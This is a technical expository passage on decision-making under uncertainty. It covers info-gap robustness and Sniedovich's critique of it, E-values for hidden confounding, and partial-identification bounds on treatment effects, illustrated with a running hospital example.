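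Ben-Haim's 2011 paper proves three *proxy theorems*, which give conditions under which the more robust decision is also more likely to meet the requirement. When those conditions hold, a decision maker can maximize the chance of success without knowing that chance.

In the simplest case, only one number is uncertain, and the result of every decision improves as that number rises. Each decision then succeeds whenever the number is above some threshold. A decision with a lower threshold tolerates a larger error. It also succeeds whenever a decision with a higher threshold does, so its chance of success is at least as high under any probability distribution. The theorem requires that neither the uncertainty sets nor the distribution depend on the decision, that the sets expand without jumps, and that both decisions have finite, positive robustness.

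Ben-Haim's foraging example meets these conditions. An animal has one unit of time left to feed. Its present site yields food at a known rate of 1.0, and another site has an estimated rate of 1.1. If the animal stays for 0.1 of the time before moving, it expects 1.09 units of food, and if it stays for 0.4 it expects 1.06. When it needs 0.90 units to survive, the longer stay tolerates an error of about 0.27 in the estimated rate and the shorter stay about 0.21. When it needs 1.03, the longer stay tolerates an error of 0.05 and the shorter stay about 0.07. The two plans tolerate the same error when it needs 1.0. Because both plans depend on the same unknown rate, the plan that tolerates more error also gives the animal the better chance of survival, whether it needs more or less than 1.0.

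The hospital's policies do not fit this pattern. Comparing current practice with treating everyone requires no theorem, since current practice is certain to achieve 0.60 and certain not to achieve 0.65. But the theorem does not cover the choice between treating everyone and treating no one. Each has its own uncertain recovery rate, and a hidden confounder like the one in the example makes one estimate too high and the other too low. Suppose the staff thought there was a 90% chance of confounding at full strength. Treating no one would then have at least a 90% chance of reaching 0.65, and treating everyone would have at most a 10% chance. Robustness would still favour treating everyone, because that policy tolerates an error of 0.05 and treating no one tolerates none.

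Another of the theorems allows the uncertainty to differ between decisions if the analyst can put the errors on a common scale. Suppose the requirement is 0.60, and the forecasts are 0.70 for treatment A and 0.68 for treatment B. Treatment A tolerates an error of 0.10 and treatment B only 0.08. But if the errors have standard deviations of 0.10 for A and 0.04 for B, these tolerances are one standard deviation for A and two for B. With normally distributed errors centred on zero, A has an 84% chance of meeting the requirement and B has a 98% chance, so the rescaled tolerances rank the treatments correctly. The analyst needs to know only that both errors have the same distribution after rescaling, not what that distribution is. This condition fails if a hidden confounder inflates A's forecast but not B's, because the errors then have different centres as well as different spreads.

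The most general theorem replaces these conditions with *coherence*, which roughly means that the sets and the unknown distribution respond to a change of decision in compatible ways. Ben-Haim proves that when a result depends on one uncertain number, and only rises or only falls as that number increases, robustness is a guide to the chance of success if and only if coherence holds. An agent that does not know the distribution cannot check whether it does. Ben-Haim suggests that competition can select for coherence, since animals or firms that happen to use coherent sets survive more often. That is plausible for foraging, which an animal repeats every day, but it offers little to a hospital that makes one decision, or to any agent whose own actions trigger a mechanism that was absent while its habits were forming.

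### A calculation that stops at the first failure

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006 and calls it a "voodoo decision theory". His main criticisms in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) are that robustness measures performance only near the estimate, even though the theory is meant for cases where the estimate may be badly wrong, and that the theory is a version of maximin, a rule from the 1940s.

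Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) gives a counterexample that shows the problem with judging plans only near the estimate. In a version with simpler numbers, two plans must keep a loss at or below 6, and the best estimate of u is zero. Plan A's loss is 2 plus the size of u, so it succeeds only when u is between −4 and 4. Plan B fails only when u is between 3 and 5 or between −5 and −3. A's robustness is 4 and B's is 3, so A ranks higher under info-gap theory. But if u could be anywhere from −100 to 100, A fails in 96% of that range and B in only 2%.

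Widening the range to run from −1,000 to 1,000 would leave both robustness figures unchanged. Sniedovich calls this the invariance property. It follows from the definition. Once a set contains a value that makes a plan fail, every larger set contains that value too, so the calculation ends there.

In the hospital, this property rules out treating no one, the policy with the highest true recovery rate. Its estimated recovery rate is 0.50, so it has no robustness at any higher requirement, and at lower requirements current practice is always more robust. The info-gap calculation started from estimates biased by the same confounder that misled the original agent.

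Ben-Haim replied in 2010 that an info-gap model is a family of sets, usually unbounded, so the analysis is not local. The best guess affects the result, but the analyst does not assume it is right and instead works out how wrong it could be while the decision still gives an adequate outcome.

This does not answer the mathematical point. The sets may expand forever, but a plan's robustness depends only on those up to its first failure. Sniedovich adds in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* that robustness does not measure how wrong the estimate is, because nobody knows the true value. The hospital's tolerance of 0.10 describes the policy and the requirement, so it is not evidence that the error is smaller than 0.10.

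How well a local measure works as a guide depends on how reliable the estimate is. Sniedovich traces the theory to Ben-Haim's 1996 book on mechanical reliability, which dealt with problems such as a thin metal shell that departs slightly from a perfect circle. The designer knows the intended shape, and small departures from it are the danger, so it makes sense to measure how large a departure the shell can withstand. Sniedovich objects that Ben-Haim's later books applied the same calculation to cases where the estimate might be little better than a guess.

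Some users have added an assumption that would justify giving most attention to values near the estimate. Jim Hall and Hamish Harvey wrote in 2009 that "values of u become increasingly unlikely as they diverge" from the estimate, in a passage that Sniedovich quotes in a 2011 instalment of the *Reviews*. But this is a claim about likelihood, which the theory was supposed to do without. It would also be false in the hospital if the staff had good reason to suspect strong confounding.

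Sniedovich's alternative, judging plans across the entire range of possibilities, requires assuming that equal stretches of the range are equally important. Plan B does better by this measure because it fails in 2% of the range, but plan A would be the right choice if u were almost certain to be between 3 and 4. The counterexample proves that robustness near an estimate can differ greatly from performance over the whole range, but it doesn't show which of them matters in a given decision.

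### Is it maximin?

Sniedovich's proof that info-gap robustness is a form of maximin takes only a few lines. Fix a decision d, and imagine a game in which the decision maker chooses a horizon h and an opponent then chooses any u in U(h). The decision maker's payoff is h if the decision meets its requirement at that u, and minus infinity if it does not. For any h, the worst payoff is therefore h if every value in U(h) is acceptable and minus infinity otherwise. Choosing h to make the worst payoff as high as possible gives the largest h for which every value is acceptable, which is the definition of robustness:

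max over h of [ min over u in U(h) of payoff(h, u) ] = robustness(d, Rc)

Suppose the policy is to treat everyone, and the recovery rate must be at least 0.60. At a horizon of 0.08, the lowest possible recovery rate is 0.62, so the payoff is 0.08. At 0.10, the lowest rate is exactly 0.60, so the payoff is 0.10. At 0.12, the rate could fall to 0.58, so the payoff is minus infinity. The best horizon is therefore 0.10, as in the table. Maximizing over decisions as well as horizons turns the info-gap rule into a maximin problem. Sniedovich also points out that the measure is the same as the *stability radius*, which engineers already used to describe how far a system can move from its normal state before it becomes unstable.

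Ben-Haim replies that the two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose the hospital believes that its estimates could be wrong by up to 0.15. Using ordinary maximin, it would choose current practice, because the lowest recovery rate at that horizon is 0.60, compared with 0.55 for treating everyone and 0.35 for treating no one. If it instead used info-gap theory and required a recovery rate of at least 0.65, it would treat everyone. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer could always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by picking a suitable horizon afterwards. But real decision makers cannot adjust their beliefs about the horizon to make the two choices agree.

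Sniedovich argues that this shows only that info-gap theory differs from one particular maximin model. The 2009 review compares it to arguing that a kangaroo is not a marsupial because it is not a koala. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, because the general maximin model lets the decision maker choose the horizon, and info-gap robustness is a special case of that model. This undermines Ben-Haim's description of the theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty".

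Ben-Haim's example is also correct, and it matters in practice. Maximin requires the hospital to say how wrong its estimates of recovery rates could be, while info-gap theory requires it to say what recovery rate it needs. Ben-Haim argues that under severe uncertainty people usually know more about their needs than about the size of their errors. This seems reasonable for a firm that must break even or a reservoir that must not run dry. It is less clear for a hospital choosing between a required recovery rate of 0.60 and one of 0.65, since that choice is a matter of judgement and changes the decision.

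The example also shows that info-gap theory is not always cautious. Ben-Haim recommends the option that is more robust at the stated requirement, even when the decision maker knows that the uncertainty exceeds what the option can tolerate. A hospital that insists on 0.65 would give up a guaranteed 0.60 for a policy that tolerates an error of only 0.05, knowing that the error could be 0.15. That gamble could be sensible if missing the target meant closure, but it is a poor one if every recovery counts equally, because the rule does not account for how far below the requirement the result might fall. A hospital can avoid this by reading the whole robustness curve and lowering its target when the tolerance looks too small. Ben-Haim allows this because deciding how much robustness is enough remains a value judgement.

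### What happened when researchers compared methods

Several studies have applied info-gap theory and a rival method to the same problem. *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) used info-gap theory and robust decision making (RDM) to compare paths for greenhouse gas emissions. In the problem it studied, the climate might respond abruptly once warming passes an unknown threshold, and policymakers might learn about the threshold over time. The two methods led to similar but not identical policy recommendations.

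Hall and colleagues point out that info-gap theory and RDM differ in how they order their analyses, treat losses and gains, and handle imprecise information about probabilities. An info-gap analyst works outward from an estimate, whereas an RDM analyst starts from a whole set of futures. Info-gap theory describes possible gains with a separate opportuneness function, while regret combines losses and missed gains in one number.

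In a 2011 review of a draft of this study, Sniedovich objects that a local analysis was unnecessary. The draft considered four strategies and 2,662 combinations of uncertain values, so a computer could have checked all 10,648 results directly. Sniedovich also disputes the draft's statement that neither method strictly ranks decisions, since Ben-Haim tells readers in his books to choose the most robust option. The disagreement is partly about what the theory is for. A local measure is one piece of evidence among several if analysts use robustness curves to inform a discussion, but if they simply choose the option with the highest robustness, their decision depends entirely on the estimate.

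Matrosov and colleagues compared info-gap theory with RDM in 2013 for water planning on the Thames, and the two methods again selected different best plans. Their work also showed that an info-gap analysis can miss some combinations of changes when several quantities are uncertain. If the analyst widens all the ranges in proportion, the calculation covers a future in which river flow falls by 10% and demand rises by 10%, then one in which both change by 20%. It may never test a 20% fall in flow with no change in demand.

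Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, compared local and global measures of robustness. They studied a water-supply zone in Sussex, in south-east England, over 50 years. They combined 72 scenarios for river flow and reservoir inflow with four for demand, making 288 futures. A plan was acceptable in a future if its risk of shortage was no higher than in the previous 50 years. They calculated this risk as the share of days with a shortage multiplied by the total volume of the shortages. A model of the existing system, run on the historical record, had 20 days with a shortage out of 18,263 and a total shortage of 388 million litres, so the limit was about 0.425.

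For the global measure, Roach and colleagues counted the share of all 288 futures in which a plan was acceptable. An optimization algorithm searched for the plans with the best combinations of low cost and high robustness. For the info-gap measure, they ranked the supply and demand scenarios by severity and started from the median of each. They then tested neighbouring scenarios, stopping in any direction where the plan failed. This method avoids the proportional widening that Matrosov and colleagues had found troublesome. Roach and colleagues applied the info-gap measure to 28,000 randomly generated plans.

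The info-gap plans cost more than the global method's plans at every level of robustness. With info-gap, reaching a robustness of just 2% cost more than £60 million, and none of the best plans scored between 20% and 60%. Plans from both methods tended to include a new extraction point on the River Arun and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir. Among plans scoring above 60%, the info-gap plans regularly included a large new reservoir at the start of the period, while the global method's plans tended to begin with a cheaper scheme to reuse treated waste water and add underground storage or another river source later. Both sets of plans added more water earlier than the local water company intended to.

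Roach and colleagues explain the difference by what they call blocking. Suppose nine futures are ranked from mild to severe, and a plan succeeds in all of them except the sixth. Its global robustness is eight out of nine, or 89%. A calculation that starts from the fifth future includes the milder ones but stops at the sixth, so it counts only five out of nine, or 56%. A plan can fail in one future and succeed in more severe ones because a single number cannot fully describe 50 years of river flow. A future with a severe early drought may rank as milder than one with many later shortages, but a plan that builds most of its capacity late will fail in the first and cope with the second.

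Part of the difference in cost follows from the scoring. The futures that the info-gap calculation reaches are always a subset of those in which the plan succeeds, so no plan can score higher on the info-gap measure than on the global one. Reaching a given score must therefore cost at least as much under info-gap if both methods choose from the same plans. The plans differed slightly here, because the optimizer found several that were missing from the random sample, but Roach and colleagues judge that this made less difference than they had expected. The additional spending under info-gap bought success in an unbroken group of futures around the median, so the result does not show that the method wastes money. Whether that success is worth paying for depends on whether the median deserves special attention, and Roach and colleagues say that nobody could assign likelihoods to the supply scenarios.

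They also tested milder and more severe starting points. The best plans hardly changed, especially at high robustness, because a plan that succeeds in most futures succeeds at all three starting points. Below 50% robustness, the milder start led to cheaper plans. The small overall change is some reassurance about Sniedovich's criticism, but all three starting points came from the same 288 futures, so the test did not cover an estimate that was wrong because the model lacked something important. The main groundwater sources and a water import from Portsmouth together supply about 26 million litres a day, and the model held their yields constant for all 50 years on the assumption that climate change would not affect them much. If that assumption were wrong, both measures of robustness would be too high, and the error would not show up in either calculation.

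## E-values: how strong a hidden cause would have to be

Info-gap theory measures how large an error a plan can tolerate, whatever the error's source. When epidemiologists suspect a specific source, a hidden confounder, they calculate how strongly it would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to produce the whole observed difference. They then consider whether such a factor is likely to exist. They usually summarize this calculation with the *E-value*.

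### Smoking and lung cancer

By the late 1950s, studies had found that smokers died of lung cancer roughly ten times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic factor might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get the disease, in which case smoking itself could be harmless.

In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues considered how strong such a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose a gene, rather than smoking, causes all the extra cancer among smokers. If the gene is twice as common among smokers as among non-smokers, smokers can have at most twice the cancer rate, even if nobody without the gene ever gets the disease. A tenfold difference therefore requires a gene at least ten times as common among smokers. The gene must also raise the risk of cancer at least tenfold, because the cancer rates of smokers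 and non-smokers cannot differ by a larger factor than the rates of people with and without the gene. Statisticians call these requirements the *Cornfield conditions*.

Cornfield and colleagues added that "no such agent has been found or suggested". Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, describes their paper as a deathblow to Fisher's hypothesis. The arithmetic alone could not rule out the hypothesis, since a sufficiently powerful gene remained possible. The case against Fisher also needed the judgement that nothing known about smokers had an effect nearly that strong.

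### The bounding factor

A confounder must be linked to both the treatment and the outcome, but the Cornfield conditions treat these links separately. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) combines them into one limit, stated for the *risk ratio*, which is the probability of the outcome among treated people divided by its probability among untreated people.

They describe the confounder with two numbers. RR_EU measures how unevenly it is spread between the treatment groups. For each level of the confounder, divide its share among the treated by its share among the untreated; RR_EU is the largest of these ratios. RR_UD measures how much the confounder matters for the outcome. Among people with the same treatment, divide the highest probability of the outcome at any level of the confounder by the lowest. RR_UD is this ratio for the treated or for the untreated,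 whichever is larger. Then:

bounding factor = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

true risk ratio ≥ observed risk ratio / bounding factor

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the treatment has no effect, and the confounder is either present or absent and multiplies the chance of the outcome by RR_UD when present. If a share p₁ of treated people and p₀ of untreated people have it, the observed risk ratio is

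[1 + (RR_UD − 1) × p₁] / [1 + (RR_UD − 1) × p₀]

With p₁/p₀ fixed at RR_EU, the expression is largest when every treated person has the confounder, so p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1/RR_EU. Substituting these values gives the bounding factor. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the same bound holds for confounders with any number of levels, for several confounders together, and for treatments whose effect depends on the confounder. As either link grows without limit, the factor approaches the value of the other link, which recovers the Cornfield conditions.

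To explain away a risk ratio of 3, each of a confounder's two links must be at least 3, and at least one must be 5.45 or more. The bounding factor, which combines the two links, must also be at least 3, and this limit is stricter. A confounder with links of 5.5 and 3.1 meets the first two conditions, but its bounding factor is only 2.24, so it could not explain away the ratio.

Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge that the words "without assumptions" in their title have a limited meaning. They assume nothing about the confounder when they state how strong it must be to explain a result. But anyone who claims that the true effect is at least a certain size must assume that the real confounder is no stronger than some stated level.

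### From the bounding factor to the E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value to replace the two numbers with one. Set both links equal to E, and find the value at which the bounding factor equals the observed risk ratio, RR:

E² / (2E − 1) = RR

E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The quadratic's other solution is below 1, but the links are defined to be at least 1. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst inverts the ratio before using the formula.

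A large study of American men gave a risk ratio of 10.73 for smoking and lung cancer, so the E-value is 10.73 + √(10.73 × 9.73), or about 20.9. Fisher's gene would have to be about 21 times as common among smokers and raise the risk of cancer about 21-fold. Either link could be weaker if the other were stronger. A gene that just met the Cornfield conditions, with both links at 10.73, would have a bounding factor of 5.63 and leave a true risk ratio of at least 1.91.

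Other findings are much more fragile. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes the case of hormone replacement therapy, which several observational studies had linked to a lower risk of cardiovascular disease. Randomized trials later found a higher risk, although the effect is still somewhat disputed. A confounder only weakly linked to the therapy, with an odds ratio of 1.13, would have been enough to explain the apparent benefit.

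The E-value for hidden confounding is unrelated to the *e-value* used in hypothesis testing. The latter is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, so a large one counts against the hypothesis. Peter Grünwald (2025) traces the recent work on it to four papers from 2019. In his example, a trial of 50 patients gives a promising but inconclusive result, and the researchers then get money for 30 more. Standard ways of combining p-values fail here because the first result influenced the decision to continue, but researchers can still multiply suitably constructed e-values from the two stages.

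### The hospital's hidden confounder

In the hospital's records, the risk ratio for recovery is 0.70/0.50 = 1.4, so the E-value is 1.4 + √(1.4 × 0.4), or about 2.15.

Severity is more than strong enough to explain the observed risk ratio of 1.4. Mild cases make up 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated, so RR_EU is 4. Patients with mild illness recover 0.80/0.30 = 2.67 times as often as those with severe illness if treated, and 0.90/0.40 = 2.25 times as often if untreated. RR_UD is the larger of these ratios, 2.67. The bounding factor is therefore (4 × 2.67)/(4 + 2.67 − 1), or about 1.88, and the true risk ratio could be as low as 1.4/1.88 = 0.74, which would mean that treatment makes recovery less likely.

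The true ratio is 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85. It is higher than the bound because the bound allows for the least favourable distribution of severity, in which all the treated patients and a quarter of the untreated ones have the mild form.

Counting failures to recover instead of recoveries gives a different E-value. The failure rates are 0.30 and 0.50, a ratio of 0.6, which inverts to 1.67 and gives an E-value of about 2.72. Both E-values are correct, because the confounder's link to the outcome is also measured in failures instead of recoveries, but the result looks more robust when failures are counted. The difference matters most for common outcomes such as this one. For rare diseases, researchers nearly always count the cases.

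### The estimate and the confidence limit

Chance could also have inflated the observed ratio. VanderWeele and Ding therefore recommend a second E-value for whichever end of the confidence interval is closer to 1. If the interval includes 1, this E-value is 1, because no confounder is needed to explain the result.

With 1,000 records, the hospital's 95% interval runs from about 1.26 to 1.55. The lower limit has an E-value of 1.83, so a confounder with both links that strong could make the data compatible with no effect. With a million records, the lower limit's E-value would rise to about 2.14. More data of the same kind cannot raise it above 2.15, the E-value of the estimate, whereas a p-value can keep shrinking toward zero.

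P-values and E-values can therefore rank findings differently. VanderWeele and Ding compare a study linking breastfeeding to less childhood leukaemia (a risk ratio of 0.80) with one linking it to less ovarian cancer in mothers (an odds ratio of 0.5). The leukaemia result has the smaller p-value, below 0.001 compared with 0.006. But its E-values are also smaller, at 1.8 for the estimate and 1.4 for the confidence limit, compared with 3.4 and 1.8 for ovarian cancer. The leukaemia study therefore provides weaker evidence that breastfeeding causes the difference, even though its evidence of an association is stronger.

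### Turning the number into a decision

To decide whether to treat everyone, the hospital must combine the E-value of 2.15 with judgments about how large a benefit would justify the treatment, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and which hidden confounders are plausible.

The formula also works for thresholds other than 1. If side effects make the treatment worthwhile only when it raises recovery by at least a tenth, the hospital needs a true ratio of at least 1.1. Dividing 1.4 by 1.1 gives 1.27, which has an E-value of 1.86, so a weaker confounder could overturn the decision than if the threshold were 1.

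Half of the hospital's patients already receive the treatment, so a policy of treating everyone would change outcomes only for the other half. Ding and VanderWeele show that the bounding factor also limits the effect on these patients, who would recover at a rate of at least 0.70 divided by the factor if treated.

| Strength of the two links | Bounding factor | Lowest true risk ratio | Lowest recovery if everyone is treated |
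|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (no confounding) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 0.66 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.61 |
| 2.15 and 2.15 (the E-value) | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.80 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 4 and 2.67 (severity) | 1.88 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

If confounding is as strong as the E-value, treating everyone could yield a recovery rate as low as 0.60, which is the hospital's current rate. A hospital that refuses to risk doing worse should treat everyone only if it is confident that the bounding factor is no more than 1.40. A hospital willing to risk losing several percentage points for a chance of reaching 0.70 could treat everyone even if confounding might be stronger.

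The hospital's staff know about severity, so they would recognize that a hidden cause could easily be as strong as 2.15. The agent can calculate the same number but has nothing to compare it with. E-values help an agent that is unaware of a confounder only if someone else suggests what could be missing.

One way to supply that view is to put probabilities on the strengths of the links. *The impossible confounder* (2025), a study of COVID-19 vaccines, draws one link at random from between 1 and 10 and the other from between 0.01 and 1, with equal weight on each order of magnitude. It then counts how often the pair would explain the vaccines' apparent benefit. The resulting probability depends on those ranges, which are weak prior assumptions rather than estimates from data.

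### What the number leaves out

In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) object that an E-value adds no information, because anyone can calculate it from the risk ratio. They also argue that no general rule can separate small E-values from large ones, and that automatic calculation may give researchers an excuse not to think about confounding.

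VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, accept that the E-value is a transformation of the estimate but argue that the new scale is easier to interpret. They imagine two studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals starting at 1.04 and 1.12. Most readers would judge the studies similarly robust, but the E-values for those limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders with links of 1.5 to both treatment and outcome are considerably rarer than those with links of 1.24. This is a reasonable defence of reporting the E-value, but readers still have to find out how strong confounders tend to be in their field.

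A more serious problem is that the E-value ignores how common the confounder is. Suppose a factor is as strongly linked to treatment and outcome as severity is, with risk ratios of 4 and 2.67, but only 4% of treated patients and 1% of untreated patients have it. It would inflate the observed risk ratio by about 5%, far less than the 88% that the bounding factor allows. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that the method is exceedingly conservative in such cases and suggest avoiding it when the confounder is known to be rare.

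The problem grows when there are many confounders. Sjölander and Greenland (2022) showed this in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, using Swedish records of 288,253 cancer patients. They examined whether patients who had used certain anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later. The records covered 14 possible confounders, and the researchers assumed there were no others. They therefore treated the risk ratio after adjusting for all 14, which was 1.15, as the true one. They then hid the confounders from the analysis and added them back one at a time.

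With all 14 confounders hidden, the observed ratio was 1.24, a bias of only 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. Yet RR_EU was 9.93 and RR_UD was 261, which put the lower bound on the true ratio at 0.13. These links are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of the 14 factors, even if few patients have them. Adjusting for the five most influential confounders cut the bias below 1%, but the lower bound was still 0.70. It passed 1 only when the analysis included 11 of the confounders.

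An analyst who considered only modest, single confounders would have found the E-value of 1.79 reassuring, though the real links were far stronger. Knowing the real links would have led an analyst to dismiss an estimate that was nearly right. The simulation shows that bias can be very small even when the links are far above the E-value. It doesn't establish how often such large gaps occur, because it uses one data set and assumes that its list of confounders is complete.

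To get around this, VanderWeele and colleagues had already proposed that researchers imagine grouping the hidden confounders into a few broad categories, just fine enough that adjusting for them would bring the estimate within 3% of the truth. Broad categories differ less than the rarest extremes do, so the links would be weaker and easier to compare with the E-value. Sjölander and Greenland accept the logic but doubt that researchers could guess how strong the links would be for a hypothetical grouping of unmeasured variables.

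The two sides also disagree about what to do when strong links seem plausible. VanderWeele and colleagues say that if the hidden confounders could raise the probability of the outcome fivefold, it may be time to look for better data. Sjölander and Greenland reply that links of this size are common even when the bias is small, so they should not by themselves end an analysis. Both sides see a use for the E-value when the concern is a single known confounder that the study did not measure. The hospital is close to this ideal case because severity has two common levels and inflates the risk ratio by a factor of 1.65, not far from the limit of 1.88.

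In *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis* (2021), MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues argue that researchers should not aim to avoid assumptions. If researchers know about a confounder, they consider it irresponsible to ignore what is known about its frequency and effects. If nobody suspects one, they call calculating an E-value "unwarranted paranoia", because epidemiology has no record of plausible findings being overturned by the discovery of an unsuspected confounder. That record is less reassuring for an automated agent with a crude model, because the model may omit a factor that every clinician knows about.

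In the title of his 2022 defence of the E-value, VanderWeele asked whether Greenland, Ioannidis and Poole were opposed to the Cornfield conditions. The E-value does rest on the same reasoning as those conditions. But Cornfield and colleagues also looked for a candidate cause strong enough to explain the data and reported finding none. An E-value reported without such a search lacks half of their argument.

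Sjölander (2020), in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, found a technical flaw in the bounds, which are not always sharp, although Ding and VanderWeele had described them that way. A bound is *sharp* if the true value could reach it, given the data and the stated links. In Sjölander's counterexample, 90% of people receive a treatment, and the outcome occurs in 99% of treated people and 90% of untreated people. With both links at 10, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.21 for the true risk ratio, but the data alone rule out anything below 0.9.

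Sjölander proves that the lower bound is sharp whenever the bounding factor is at most 1 divided by the outcome rate among the untreated. In the hospital, that limit is 1/0.50 = 2, so the bound of 0.74 is sharp. The flaw never affects the E-value, because the E-value uses a bounding factor equal to the observed risk ratio, which cannot exceed the limit. Some confounder as strong as the E-value could therefore always explain the result, although a particular confounder of that strength might not.

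### How researchers have used E-values

*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 87 papers, published up to the end of 2018, that cited the method's founding articles and reported E-values for their own data. The papers contained 516 E-values. Only 14 papers concluded that hidden confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions, and 7 of those named a possible confounder. Only 19 of the 87 compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field.

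The size of the E-value was barely related to whether authors thought confounding was likely to affect their result. The median was 1.82 for the 348 E-values whose authors thought it unlikely, 1.88 for the 43 whose authors thought it likely, and 2.02 for the 125 whose authors made no comment. Sjölander and Greenland point out that 1.82 is almost the same as the E-value in their simulation, where the real links were many times stronger.

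Blum and colleagues also matched 69 of the papers with others from the same journal issues that did not use E-values. Of the matched papers without E-values, 52 did not comment on unmeasured confounding. Of the 69 with E-values, 44 concluded that confounding was unlikely to affect their findings. The comparison cannot show whether those 44 were wrong, because nobody knows how much confounding each study had. It also cannot show that E-values made authors complacent, because authors may have reported them mainly when they were already confident.

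VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, are troubled by how little discussion of confounding the control papers contained, and see this as a reason to require some form of sensitivity analysis. They note that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value only for the estimate. E-values for the confidence limit matched authors' judgments about confounding somewhat better. Their median was 1.49 where authors thought confounding unlikely to matter and 1.28 where they thought it likely, though nobody tested the difference statistically.

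Some papers use a threshold E-value as evidence of causation, although VanderWeele and Ding explicitly declined to set one. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, cites 1.25 as the threshold above which E-values are generally considered to indicate a causal effect. The hospital's harmful treatment would easily exceed that threshold. The study also gives 9 as the E-value for tobacco and lung cancer, apparently confusing it with the risk ratio; a risk ratio of 9 has an E-value of about 17.5. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* (2026) reports E-values of 1.63 for its estimate and 1.16 for the confidence limit, and warns readers not to treat them as evidence of causality.

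VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that authors report the E-value for the confidence limit, discuss specific confounders they could not measure, and compare the E-value with how strong the links were for variables that they or earlier researchers measured. They also want journals to require a sensitivity analysis in every observational study, because authors who have a choice may report only large E-values.

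## Bounds on causal effects and policies chosen by their worst case

An E-value is the strength a hidden cause would need to explain away a finding. In *partial identification*, the analyst instead calculates the range of causal effects consistent with the data and a stated set of assumptions. An agent can then judge a policy by the bottom of its range and adopt it only if that worst case is better than current practice.

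### What the records alone imply

Observations cannot in general determine the effect of an intervention, as Bareinboim and colleagues proved, but they can still rule out many possible effects. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 how to calculate which effects they rule out.

In the hospital, half the patients received the treatment and 70% of them recovered. Treating everyone would not change their results. The other half's recovery rate with treatment, q, is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1. The overall recovery rate if everyone were treated is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × q, which lies between 0.35 and 0.85. By the same reasoning, the rate if no one were treated is between 0.25 and 0.75. The effect of treatment is the difference between the two rates, so it lies between 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40 and 0.85 − 0.25 = +0.60.

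In 1994 Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl turned such problems into an optimization that a computer can solve. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, writes out their program for one treatment and one outcome. Every patient is one of four types: those who recover either way, those who recover neither way, those whom the treatment helps and those whom it harms. The records do not reveal anyone's type, but they narrow it down:

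| Group | Patients per 1,000 | Possible types |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 350 | Helped, or recovers either way |
| Treated, did not recover | 150 | Harmed, or recovers neither way |
| Untreated, recovered | 250 | Harmed, or recovers either way |
| Untreated, did not recover | 250 | Helped, or recovers neither way |

The effect is the share of patients helped minus the share harmed. At worst, the treatment harms 150 + 250 = 400 patients and helps none. At best, it helps 350 + 250 = 600 and harms none. These are Manski's limits again. Whatever the four counts are, the two totals add up to the number of patients, here 1,000, so the range for a yes-or-no outcome is always one unit wide and includes zero. More records make the ends of the range more precise but do not narrow it.

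Reporting a range is useful because it lets readers separate what comes from the data from what comes from the assumptions. Suppose the staff assume that the treatment never harms anyone. The range shrinks to between 0 and +0.60, which excludes the true effect of −0.10. The conclusion is wrong, but anyone who compares the two ranges can see that the assumption, not the data, removed the negative values.

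Better data can also narrow the range. In one of Bellot's examples, a randomized offer encourages people to enrol in a programme but affects their outcome only through enrolment. By Manski's formula, the success rate would be between 0.15 and 0.71 if everyone enrolled. Taking the offer's randomization into account narrows this to between 0.28 and 0.62.

### Why records alone cannot certify a better policy

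An agent that acts on the worst case runs into a strict limit if it has only observational records. Let π(t | x) be the probability that a new policy chooses option t for a patient with recorded characteristics x. In the worst case, a patient recovers only if the new policy chooses the option the patient actually had, and the patient recovered with it. Adding up over all options and characteristics gives:

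worst case of π = Σ P(x, t, recovered) × π(t | x)

≤ Σ P(x, t, recovered) = current recovery rate

The second line follows because no probability exceeds 1. In the hospital, the worst case is 0.35 for treating everyone, 0.25 for treating no one and 0.30 for deciding by coin toss, compared with a known 0.60 for current practice.

The records are always compatible with a world in which the clinicians already choose perfectly. In that world, every patient who recovered would not have recovered under the other option, and every patient who did not recover would not have recovered under either, so changing treatments cannot help and may do harm. Recording more characteristics does not solve the problem, because the inequality holds for any x. To certify an improvement, an agent needs an experiment or an assumption that rules out this world.

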